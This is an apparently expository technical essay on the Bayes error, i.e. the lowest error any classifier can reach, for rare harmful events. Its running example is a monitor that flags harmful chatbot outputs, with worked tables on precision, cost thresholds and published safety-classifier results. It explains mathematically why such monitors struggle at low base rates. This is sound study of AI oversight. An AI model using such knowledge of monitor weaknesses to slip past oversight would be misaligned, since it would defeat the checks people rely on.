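# How accurate a classifier of rare harmful events can be: limits from the Bayes error

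## The Bayes error and what rarity does to it

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given problem with given inputs. A classifier is any rule that uses information about a case to assign it to a class, such as tumour or no tumour. Better training, more data or a larger model can remove some of a classifier's mistakes. The Bayes error is the rate of the mistakes that remain because two cases can look exactly alike to the classifier and still belong to different classes, so no rule gets both right.

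The Bayes error is a decades-old idea from statistics. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, describe using it to separate the faults of the current model from the difficulty of the task. When a model's error is already close to the Bayes error, more training or a bigger model is unlikely to help.

A monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or activity and flags some of them as harmful. Because harmful cases are rare, a monitor that catches nearly all of them can still have a higher error rate than one that flags nothing.

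### The lowest error rate, worked by hand

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a crude monitor receives only the topic of each. The base rate, π, is the share of all cases that belong to the rare class. Here it is 10%, far higher than in most monitoring problems. The posterior probability, η(x), is the probability that a case with observed input x belongs to the rare class. In this example, x is the topic.

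| Topic (x) | Outputs | Harmful | η(x) | Fewest possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday talk | 700 | 7 | 0.01 | 7 |
| General chemistry | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Reaction recipes | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 24 |
| Named toxic agents | 40 | 37 | 0.925 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 54 |

The monitor has no way to tell one recipe from another. If it leaves all 60 alone it misses 36 harmful ones, and if it flags all 60 it wrongly flags 24 harmless ones, so flagging is better. The same reasoning applies on every row: choose whichever class is more probable, which means flagging when η(x) is above one half. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes-optimal classifier. On input x it errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the average of that quantity over all cases is the Bayes error:

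E* = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits this expression to a 1968 work by Cover. In the table it comes to 54 mistakes in 1,000, or 5.4%. A monitor that flagged only the toxic agents would make 66 mistakes. Twelve of those, or 1.2 percentage points, are reducible error, which a better rule could remove. No rule that uses only the topic could remove the other 54.

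*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) lists mislabelled samples and measurement noise among the reasons η can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Another reason, which matters a good deal for harm, is that a label can depend on what happens after the text is written. A reaction recipe reads the same whether a teacher or a poisoner asked for it. If "harmful" means that somebody later used the text to hurt people, two identical texts can carry different labels, and studying the text more closely will not separate them. A class whose members depend on what happens later is an outcome-defined class.

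### The same limit as a distance between two distributions

A second form of the Bayes error starts from the two classes. Let p1(x) be the share of harmful outputs that fall on topic x, and p0(x) the share of harmless ones. Then π·p1(x) is the fraction of all outputs that are both harmful and on topic x, (1 − π)·p0(x) is the harmless counterpart, and the best rule loses the smaller of the two. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b − |a − b|). Adding this up over all inputs gives

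E* = ½(1 − ∫ |π·p1(x) − (1 − π)·p0(x)| dx)

with a sum in place of the integral when, as here, the inputs are discrete. The four differences in the table are 0.686, 0.160, 0.012 and 0.034. They add up to 0.892, and half of the remaining 0.108 is again 0.054.

When the classes are equally common, the formula simplifies to E* = ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, ½∫|p1(x) − p0(x)| dx. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. It also equals the largest difference any rule can achieve between its true positive rate, or recall (the share of rare-class cases it flags), and its false positive rate (the share of common-class cases it flags). In the example, the Bayes-optimal rule flags 73 of the 100 harmful outputs and 27 of the 900 harmless ones, for a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of 3%. The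 total variation is 0.70.

### Why a low error rate says little about a rare class

With a total variation of 0.70, a balanced mix of harmful and harmless outputs would have a Bayes error of 15%. At a base rate of 10%, the Bayes error was 5.4%. It is lower because harmful outputs make up less of the total, so there is less to get wrong. The topics overlap exactly as much as before, and the monitor is no better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

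In general, a trivial classifier that labels every case "harmless" errs only on the rare cases, so its error rate is π. The best rule can do no worse, so E* ≤ π. For a class that makes up one case in a million, the Bayes error is at most one in a million even if the input is pure noise. Ushio and colleagues (2026) note that under severe imbalance a trivial classifier gets close to zero error while learning nothing. In such cases they prefer the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate. Its lowest possible value is ½(1 − TV) at every base rate, which is 15% in the example.

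A larger example shows how misleading the ordinary error rate can be. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful and a monitor has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 99 of the harmful outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is just under 1%. It makes 10,000 mistakes (9,999 false flags and one miss), while a monitor that never flagged anything would make only 100. Its error rate is therefore 100 times as high, even though it finds 99% of the harmful outputs.

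Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to a medical test and then to software that detects break-ins on a computer network. He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from real intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. At low base rates, this percentage depends much more on the false alarm rate than on recall. Cutting recall to 70% would lower it to 58%, whereas raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%.

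Axelsson worried that security staff would stop trusting a detector that raised too many false alarms. He cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though he found no experiments on security staff. This worry is fair, but low precision alone does not make a monitor useless. In the example above, reviewers who read the 10,098 flagged outputs find 99 harmful ones. Without the monitor, they would have to read almost all of the million outputs to find as many.

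### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in the form of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is p1(x)/p0(x), or how many times more often an observation occurs in the rare class than in the common one. In the topic table, toxic agents account for 37% of harmful outputs and a third of one percent of harmless ones, a ratio of 111. Seeing that topic raises prior odds of 1 to 9 to posterior odds of about 12 to 1. General chemistry accounts for 20% of each class, so its ratio is 1 and seeing it doesn't change the odds.

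The likelihood ratio of a flag is recall divided by the false positive rate. For half of all flags to be correct, the posterior odds must be 1, so this ratio must be the inverse of the prior odds. At a base rate of one in a million, recall must be about a million times the false positive rate. A monitor that caught half of all harmful outputs would have to flag no more than about one harmless output in two million.

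Current monitors are far from that at the settings their developers publish. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open safety classifier and compares it with seven other open models, with each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The new classifier did best, catching 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests, which gives ratios of detection rate to false-positive rate of about 19 and 16. The table shows what the better ratio would mean at different base rates, assuming the classifier does as well on live traffic as on its benchmark.

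| Base rate | Precision at 93.2% recall and a 5% false positive rate | False positive rate at which half the flags would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.0093% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0019% | 0.000093% |

The 5% limit is a point of comparison, not a ceiling on what the classifier can do. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but also lower recall somewhat, and the ratio would probably rise. It is hard to find out how far it could rise, because a tester needs about three million harmless outputs with no false flags to show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one in a million.

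By the same arithmetic, a detector can do well on a test set and poorly in use. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish-language safety classifier, used one test set in which 43.7% of the items are harmful and another in which all of them are. It compared its results with earlier figures from real user traffic, where only a few percent of inputs are harmful. On that traffic, Qwen3Guard, a widely used detector, had a precision of 11.4%, while a more selective Polish model reached 77.7%. Rarity may not be the only reason for Qwen3Guard's low precision, since the model also looks for categories, such as privacy and elections, that have no counterpart in the Polish policy. Each set of results is correct for its own mix of cases, but a ranking of detectors on one mix need not hold on the other.

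### Ranking cases and choosing a threshold

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold gives the highest recall any rule can have at the same false positive rate, a result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each topic in the table, the likelihood ratio is the recall gained by flagging that topic divided by the false positive rate it adds, so the monitor should flag the topics with the highest ratios first. Flagging toxic agents gives 37% recall at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Adding recipes raises these to 73% and 3%, and adding general chemistry raises them to 93% and 23%. Everyday talk comes last. A monitor that flagged only general chemistry would have 20% recall at a 20% false positive rate, no better than flagging outputs at random.

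Bobbia and Stoev (2026) show in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* that, among all rules that raise alarms equally often, a threshold on the likelihood ratio has the highest precision. This result suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. They add that the ratio has a known formula in only a handful of cases and that it remains difficult to estimate from data.

Changing the base rate moves every posterior probability up or down together, so it does not affect this ranking. A good monitor therefore needs to rank the few worst-looking cases finely, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting a safety classifier reason before it answered improved its overall accuracy but cut its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Ovalle and colleagues saw something similar when they compared their classifier with a much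 larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on requests. DeepSeek's F1, a score that combines precision and recall at a model's default setting, was 88.5%, close to their classifier's 88.8%. Under the 5% limit, however, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, while their classifier caught 78.6%. They attribute this to reasoning models' scores bunching up near 0 and 1. A threshold cannot separate cases with nearly the same score, so tightening it to remove false positives also removes many true positives.

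Where to put the threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Write C_FP for the cost of a false flag and C_FN for the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Flagging a case then costs (1 − η)·C_FP on average, and leaving it alone costs η·C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

η > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and the rule achieves the Bayes error. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that acting as if one class were true can be the best choice even when the other is more probable. His example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

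Compared with never flagging, the monitor with 99% recall adds 9,999 false flags and prevents 99 misses. It makes more errors overall, but it is still worth running if a miss does more than 101 times as much harm as a false flag. This condition is easily met if a miss lets through a reply that helps somebody make a weapon and a false flag takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. It is much harder to meet if each false flag blocks a researcher's work.

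The cost rule is valid only if η is correct for the traffic being monitored, but developers often train monitors on data in which harmful cases are common. Elkan gives a correction for the change in base rate, which assumes that the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. For example, if one case in 10,000 is harmful, a case that scores 0.99 under a balanced training set has a corrected probability of about 1%. A team that applied its cost threshold to the uncorrected score would flag far too many cases.

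### More inputs, and less

The Bayes error depends on the classifier's inputs as well as on the problem. Suppose the monitor's software merges general chemistry and reaction recipes into a single topic. The new topic holds 260 outputs, 56 of them harmful, so the best rule flags none of them. It makes 56 mistakes on these outputs, up from 44 when the topics were separate, and the Bayes error rises from 5.4% to 6.6%. Merging reaction recipes with toxic agents would not raise the Bayes error, because the best rule already flagged both.

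*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing an input never lowers the Bayes error. The error stays the same only if the processing never merges inputs that the best rule would flag with inputs that it would pass. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) gives a simple example of processing that can raise the error. Replacing a number with its absolute value can give inputs from different classes the same value. Keeping the original number alongside the processed one never raises the Bayes error.

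Extra inputs can lower the limit but never raise it, since a rule can ignore them. A monitor that also receives a user's earlier requests, or the information that the account belongs to a hospital laboratory, may be able to tell apart two recipes with identical text, and so remove some of the error that no text-only monitor could. Although the limit cannot rise, a real classifier trained on a few thousand examples can get worse when its developers add inputs, because it picks up chance patterns.

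### What a measured error can prove

No classifier's true error rate is below E*, so any classifier's measured error is an upper bound on E*, apart from sampling error. Ushio and colleagues use this in their 2025 paper for a standard set of 10,000 test photographs sorted into two groups. An image model misclassified five of them, or 0.05%, which they could take as an upper bound on the Bayes error without knowing how the photographs were distributed. For rare classes, this bound is often useless. The monitor with 99% recall had an error rate of 1%, so E* is at most 1%, but the base rate already implies that E* is at most 0.01%.

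A lower bound is much harder to establish, because it is a claim about every possible rule, including those that nobody has tried. Anyone who knows π, p1 and p0 can compute the Bayes error from the formulas above, but *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* notes that these are rarely known in real problems. Data alone cannot make up for not knowing them. If no two outputs in a sample are alike, the text of each output might determine its label in a pattern too irregular for anyone to have spotted, so that a perfect rule exists and E* is 0. Each label might instead be a fair coin toss, so that E* is one half. The two kinds of sample look the same, so any method of estimation must be off by at least a quarter, on average, in one of the two situations. To bound the Bayes error from below, a researcher has to add either an assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar values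 of η, or further information, such as several independent labels for the same case.

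## Two overlapping bell curves as one class becomes rare

In the topic example, a trivial classifier made 100 mistakes and the best rule made 54, or 46% fewer. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, found that when the two classes follow overlapping bell curves, this percentage reduction falls towards zero as the rare class becomes rarer, even for a Bayes-optimal classifier.

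They call the percentage the relative cost reduction. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, and E is a classifier's error rate, it equals

1 − E/π = recall − false positive rate × (1 − π)/π

In their example, a trivial classifier gets 1% of cases wrong and a better one gets 0.4% wrong, a reduction of 60%. A classifier with a 20% error rate on balanced classes also achieves a 60% reduction, because guessing would get half of those cases wrong. Unlike the plain error rate, this measure does not improve just because there are fewer rare cases to miss, and a perfect classifier scores 100% at any base rate. The difficulty comes from the odds against the rare class, which multiply the false positive rate on the right-hand side of the formula. These odds are 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1% and 9,999 to 1 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

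### Cost curves

*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) compares classifiers on a chart with the base rate on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the error rate on the vertical axis. A classifier with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line. Its height is the false positive rate at the left edge, where there are no positives, and the miss rate at the right edge, where there are only positives. The trivial classifier, which always picks the more common class, forms a triangle that rises from zero to 50% at a base rate of 0.5 and falls back to zero.

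A classifier that gets 10% of each class wrong plots as a flat line at 10%. The line is below the triangle only for base rates between 10% and 90%, which Drummond and Holte call the classifier's operating range. Outside that range, always predicting the more common class makes fewer mistakes. Researchers can easily overlook this limit. When Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier comparison of training methods on sonar data, two of the comparison's four cost ratios were outside the operating range of every classifier they trained.

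Each threshold gives a different line, and the cost curve follows the lowest line at each base rate, which comes from the best threshold for that rate. For a Bayes-optimal classifier, this curve is E* plotted against the base rate.

The main figure in *Learning to Live with False Alarms* has three of these curves. Each comes from a pair of normal distributions with a variance of 1, one for each class. Drummond and Holte chose the distances between the means so that the best classifier would remove 20%, 50% or 80% of the trivial error when the classes were balanced. By an imbalance of about 20:1, they report, the 20% and 50% curves were nearly indistinguishable from the triangle. The 80% curve had fallen to one half at about 10:1 and to one quarter at about 50:1. The formula for the normal distribution gives more exact values:

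| Distance between means | Error removed at balance | At 10:1 | At 20:1 | At 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 20% | under 0.001% | almost nil | almost nil |
| 1.35 | 50% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 2.56 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 28% |

Practical classifiers do worse. *Severe Class Imbalance*, a companion paper by Drummond and Holte, tested the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each case the label of the most similar training example. Its best curve started at 80% and fell to 50% at 10:1 and 10% at 50:1. Beyond 100:1, the method made more mistakes than the trivial classifier.

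### The 80% curve by hand

Suppose that harmless cases have a mean score of 0 and harmful cases have a mean score of 2.56, both with a standard deviation of 1. When the classes are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the means, at 1.28. One tenth of each class falls on the wrong side, so E* is 10%.

For other base rates, write d for the distance between the means. The likelihood ratio at score x is exp(dx − d²/2), and the best rule flags a case when this exceeds the odds against the rare class, (1 − π)/π. Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

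t = d/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/d

Recall is then Φ(d − t) and the false positive rate is Φ(−t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) derives the same threshold shift for data with any number of dimensions.

At a base rate of 1 in 100, the threshold rises by ln(99)/2.56 = 1.79, from 1.28 to 3.07. This is half a standard deviation above the average harmful case, so only 30% of harmful cases score that high. Out of a million cases, 10,000 of them harmful, the best rule catches about 3,050 and wrongly flags about 1,040. It therefore makes about 8,000 mistakes, 20% fewer than the trivial classifier's 10,000.

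When 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, the logarithm is 9.21 and the threshold is 4.87. Out of 100 million cases, again with 10,000 harmful, the best rule catches 104 and wrongly flags 54. Flagging nothing would make 10,000 mistakes, and the best rule makes 50 fewer, a reduction of half a percent.

The scores are as informative as before. The total variation between the classes is still 0.80, and the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, is still about 0.965. Drummond and Holte complain that measures of this kind hide the effect of severe imbalance. The best rule flags so few cases because very few scores are high enough to make a case more likely harmful than harmless.

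### What the tails have to do with it

The result depends to some extent on the normal distribution, which was chosen for convenience. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte tried a family of distributions with heavier and lighter tails, setting the means so that the best classifier always had a 20% error rate when the classes were balanced, 60% below the trivial error. With normal distributions, this reduction fell to 16% at 10:1. With heavier-tailed distributions, it was only about 10% or less beyond that ratio.

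The Laplace distribution has the heaviest tails in the family, and the paper reports no improvement over the trivial classifier for it at about 8:1. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 6.25:1. In the tails of two Laplace distributions, both densities fall at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio levels off at 6.25. Once the odds against the rare class exceed that number, every case is more likely to belong to the common class, whatever its score, and the best rule flags nothing. The likelihood ratio is also capped in the previous section's topic table, where the highest value is 111. If one in a thousand outputs were harmful, the best rule that used only the topic would therefore flag nothing.

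Two overlapping uniform distributions, which have no tails, behave differently. At a 20% error rate, 60% of the positives lie where no negatives fall. The best rule can flag all of these without any false alarms, so it removes 60% of the trivial error at every base rate.

Drummond and Holte make the same point with a single attribute that takes the values A, B and C. In one dataset, 100 positives have value A and 100 have B, while 100 negatives have B and 100 have C. In another, the positives split 120, 60 and 20 across the three values, and the negatives split 20, 60 and 120. When the classes are balanced, the best rule misclassifies 25% of cases in both datasets. As positives become rarer, the best rule in the first dataset still catches the half with value A, which removes 50% of the trivial error (the error from flagging nothing). In the second dataset, value A is only six times as common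 among positives as among negatives, so the best rule flags nothing once negatives outnumber positives by more than 6 to 1.

They conclude that the relative reduction holds up only if "pure regions" contain a large fraction of each class. More exactly, as π approaches zero, the share of error that the best classifier removes falls to the fraction of rare-class cases that lie where common-class cases never do. That fraction is zero for two normal distributions.

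### Buying recall with false alarms

So far both mistakes have carried the same loss. If a miss carries a greater loss, the best rule flags more, and the trivial classifier to beat is either flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever has the lower expected loss. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) restates the previous section's loss-based threshold as a threshold on the likelihood ratio, equal to the odds against the rare class multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false flag to the loss from a miss. Multiplying the loss from a miss by 100 therefore has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying the odds of the rare class by 100.

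The table applies this to the 80% pair of curves at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Recall | False positive rate | False flags per correct flag | Cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00005% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.10% | 34 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 1.5% | 225 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10% | 1,111 | 80% |

High recall becomes worth having, but the best rule then flags a tenth of all harmless cases to get it. Drummond and Holte accept this, and say users should put up with the false alarms when the rare event is costly. They suggest persuading users by showing them the cost calculation. If the event is not very costly, they see little to do but wait for it to happen. They also insist that the high cost must really exist in the application, and that a developer shouldn't invent one to make up for the imbalance.

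Axelsson had already made the previous section's argument about false alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and Drummond and Holte cite him. He doubted that any detector could keep to one false alarm per 100,000 events while catching at least half of the intrusions. In 2000 he compared published test results with this target. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour raised far too many false alarms, but some that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close. His argument takes a detector's recall and false positive rate as given, so it leaves open the possibility of a better detector. Drummond and Holte narrowed that possibility by assuming the best possible detector for the inputs and resetting its threshold at every base rate.

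Security teams handle false alarms on a large scale. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* studied 115 million network alerts at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. About half of the alerts correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. The network alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks. The centre's network is unusually open, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Attacks are a rare class in this data only if failed attacks are excluded. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the machine it reaches, and a network sensor may have no data about that machine. Since 2020 the centre's software has also automatically blocked the addresses behind some alerts, so false alarms take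 less staff time.

Drummond and Holte also suggest reducing the imbalance by redefining the class. One of them had worked on detecting failing train wheels. If one wheel in 10,000 is failing, independently of the others, then about 4% of trains with 400 wheels have a failing wheel, so predicting which trains need an inspection is a far less imbalanced problem. In their other example, two other researchers detected phone fraud by classifying whole days of a customer's calls instead of single calls. The phone example is more convincing because a fraudster may make many calls in a day, so a day contains more evidence than a call does. A train with one bad wheel still has 399 sound ones, each of which could produce a misleading reading.

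### Four objections

Drummond and Holte answered several objections in advance, including that a small gain may be worth having because half a percent of a very large loss is a lot of money. They replied that such cases are unusual and that a company should judge savings as a percentage of its total costs. This is not a good answer, because a classifier is worth building if it saves more than it costs to build and run, whatever percentage of the company's total costs it saves.

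Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gave a better reason to distrust small gains, arguing that comparisons between classifiers often leave out important aspects of real problems, including uncertainty about the conditions in which people will use them. With the two bell curves, if a team sets its threshold for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is half that, 100 million cases yield about 52 correct flags and 54 false ones, so the team would have made slightly fewer mistakes by flagging nothing. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, accepted Hand's general argument but identified an important exception: researchers can compare classifiers even when the base rate and the costs are unknown. For example, if one classifier's cost curve is lower than another's at every point, it is the better choice whatever the base rate and costs are.

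Some users need to find only a few cases, as long as most of the flagged cases are correct. Drummond and Holte mention a successful application in particle physics, with an imbalance of a million to one, where the researchers could ignore the great majority of positives, but they argue that finding a tiny fraction of anomalies is rarely of much use. That is true of engine failures, where each missed failure does its own damage, but less true when the same person causes many of the events. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best rule catches only 1% of harmful cases, but two thirds of its flags are correct. Someone who made 100 harmful requests would have about a 65% chance of being caught at least once if the requests' scores were independent.

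The objection that real data may contain little noise is harder to answer. Noise here means that cases with the same observed features belong to different classes. Drummond and Holte admit that they can only speculate about how much of it is inherent in real problems. As evidence, they ran C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on three datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI):

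| Dataset | Error rate at balance | Where the trivial classifier became better |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | highest of the three | when about 20% of cases were positive, close to the actual share |
| Glass2 | about 20% | at an imbalance below 10:1 |
| Vote | under 5% | at an imbalance above 100:1 |

This is weak evidence of noise, because a classifier's error rate is only an upper bound on the Bayes error. A better program might have found patterns that C4.5 missed, and Drummond and Holte allow that some of the errors may be the algorithm's fault. In a companion paper, they looked more directly for pure regions with an informal test on ten UCI datasets. They checked whether each leaf of C4.5's trees, meaning each group into which it sorts cases, contained a single class. On six datasets, few leaves did. On three more, the large pure or nearly pure leaves were all for the common class. On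 the tenth, a chess endgame, C4.5 found pure leaves almost everywhere and kept a very low error rate even at extreme imbalance. In a chess endgame the position on the board determines the correct label, which is not the case for a patient's prognosis.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information*, also expect the classes to overlap in fraud detection, even when a company has plenty of fraud cases to learn from. Their further claim that classification becomes "infinitely" difficult as the rare class vanishes is too strong. They base it on the information gained over the base rate, which goes to zero. But they measure that gain as the absolute reduction in expected loss, which goes to zero even for a perfect classifier because there is less and less loss to remove. The relative measure that Drummond and Holte use does not have this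 defect.

For one large family of algorithms, the evidence so far supports Drummond and Holte against the last objection, that better algorithms will come. SMOTE (2002) creates artificial rare-class examples for training by interpolating between real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 methods of this type. In the papers that proposed them, the new methods beat the original SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong classifier and tune its threshold, and that resampling makes the predicted probabilities less accurate. The review covers only data in tables, but the bell curves may explain why the gains are small, since artificial examples can change where a classifier draws its threshold but cannot move the two distributions apart.

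Drummond and Holte concede that if today's mistakes come from poor representations of the data, the Bayes error might be close to zero, and an algorithm that extracts more from each case could do much better. They say the problem would disappear only if there were extremely large regions without any noise, and they leave it to the reader to judge how likely that is.

The condition is correct if the class can become rarer without limit, but it is stricter than necessary for any particular base rate. At 1 in 10,000, a region that holds most of the harmful cases can also contain harmless ones, as long as the share of harmless cases that fall there is well below 1 in 10,000. The bell curves can meet this looser condition if the classifier has more information. Five independent readings of each case, each as informative as the original score, would increase the distance between the means from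 2.56 to 5.73, and the best rule would then remove about 86% of the trivial error instead of half a percent. Five models that read the same text would probably share many of their mistakes, so their readings would not be independent.

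## Bounding the Bayes error from samples

The calculations for the two bell curves used the formula for each curve, but a developer normally has only a sample of labelled cases and must estimate from it how low the error rate could go. Statisticians have found several upper and lower bounds on E* that are easier to calculate or estimate than E* itself. For a rare class, however, many of the upper bounds are higher than the error rate of a classifier that flags nothing.

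The Bayes error E* is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all cases. This function has a sharp corner at η = ½. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, describe a family of bounds that replace min(η, 1 − η) with a smoother function of η. If the smoother function is never smaller than min(η, 1 − η), its average is an upper bound on E*. For most of these functions, a second inequality uses the same average to give a lower bound. The table shows the bounds from four of these functions for the curves whose means are 2.56 apart, assuming an unlimited sample.

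| | Function averaged | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True E* | min(η, 1 − η) | 10.0% | 0.80% | 0.00995% |
| Flagging nothing | η | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Bhattacharyya | √(η(1 − η)) | 5.1% to 22% | 0.19% to 4.4% | 0.0019% to 0.44% |
| Chernoff (upper bound only) | η^α · (1 − η)^(1−α) | 22% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nearest neighbour and spanning tree | 2η(1 − η) | 7.9% to 14.6% | 0.67% to 1.33% | 0.0097% to 0.0194% |
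| Entropy | half the entropy of the label, in bits | 6.5% to 17.3% | 0.43% to 2.0% | 0.0065% to 0.050% |

### Bounds from the overlap of the curves

The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never larger than their geometric mean, √(ab). Taking a = π·p1(x) and b = (1 − π)·p0(x) and adding up over all inputs gives the Bhattacharyya bound:

E* ≤ √(π(1 − π)) · ρ, where ρ = ∫ √(p1(x)·p0(x)) dx

The overlap coefficient ρ is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it equals exp(−d²/8), which is 0.44 here. The bound is popular because ρ has a simple formula for many common distributions, as Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014) note in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*. A developer who assumes the distributions are normal can estimate their means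 and standard deviation from a sample and put them into the formula.

The square root makes the upper bound useless for rare classes, because when the base rate falls by a factor of 100, its square root falls by a factor of only 10. In this example, the upper bound exceeds the trivial error once the odds against the rare class pass 1/ρ², or about 5 to 1. It is 4.4 times the trivial error at a base rate of 1% and 44 times at 0.01%. The lower bound is close to ρ²π for small base rates, or 19% of the trivial error, so it does not rule out a classifier that removes 81% of that error. At a base rate of 0.01%, the best rule removes only half a percent of it.

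The Chernoff bound uses a weighted geometric mean, a^α · b^(1−α), and the developer may choose any α between 0 and 1. For the bell curves,

E* ≤ π^α · (1 − π)^(1−α) · exp(−α(1 − α)d²/2)

The bound is lowest at α = ½ + ln((1 − π)/π)/d². With balanced classes, α is ½ and this is the Bhattacharyya bound. As harmful cases become rarer, α rises, and it reaches 1 when ln((1 − π)/π) equals d²/2, at odds of about 26 to 1, or a base rate of 3.6%. At α = 1 the right-hand side is π, which is the error rate of flagging nothing, and the Chernoff bound equals that error rate for any rarer class.

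Choosing an α other than ½ can lower the bound when the classes are unequal, although Devroye and colleagues remark that such a choice "has no practical interpretation". At a base rate of 10%, it lowers the bound from 13.2% to 9.1%, just below the 10% error of always predicting the more common class. The true E* is 4.8%.

The quantity d²/2 is the average log-likelihood ratio among harmful cases. For any pair of distributions, the Chernoff bound is below π only if this average exceeds the log odds against the rare class, which roughly means that a typical harmful case must be suspicious enough to flag. At a base rate of 1%, the typical harmful case is not suspicious enough, but 30% of harmful cases are. The best rule gets its 20% reduction in error by flagging those cases, and the Chernoff bound does not reflect any of that reduction.

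### Counting neighbours from the other class

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar case, which in a very large sample is so close that it has practically the same η. Two cases with the same η have different labels with probability 2η(1 − η), so the rule's error rate approaches the average of this quantity, E_NN. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that E* ≤ E_NN ≤ 2E*(1 − E*). The first inequality holds because 2η(1 − η) is the smaller of η and 1 − η multiplied by twice the larger, and twice the larger is at least 1. Solving the second inequality for E* gives a bracket:

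½(1 − √(1 − 2E_NN)) ≤ E* ≤ E_NN

Berisha and colleagues get the same bracket another way. They connect all the cases, harmful and harmless, in a minimum spanning tree, which is the network of straight links with the smallest total length. To estimate E_NN, they count the links that join a harmful case to a harmless one and divide by the number of cases. Suppose ten outputs, ranked by a single score, are five harmless, one harmful, one harmless and three harmful. The tree links each output to the next in rank, and three of these links join a harmful output to a harmless one. The estimate of E_NN is therefore 0.3, and the bracket for E* is 18% to 30%.

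The method works because the links join nearby cases, which in a large sample have nearly equal η. In the paper's notation the bounds are ½ − ½√D and ½ − ½D, where

D = ∫ (π·p1(x) − (1 − π)·p0(x))² / (π·p1(x) + (1 − π)·p0(x)) dx

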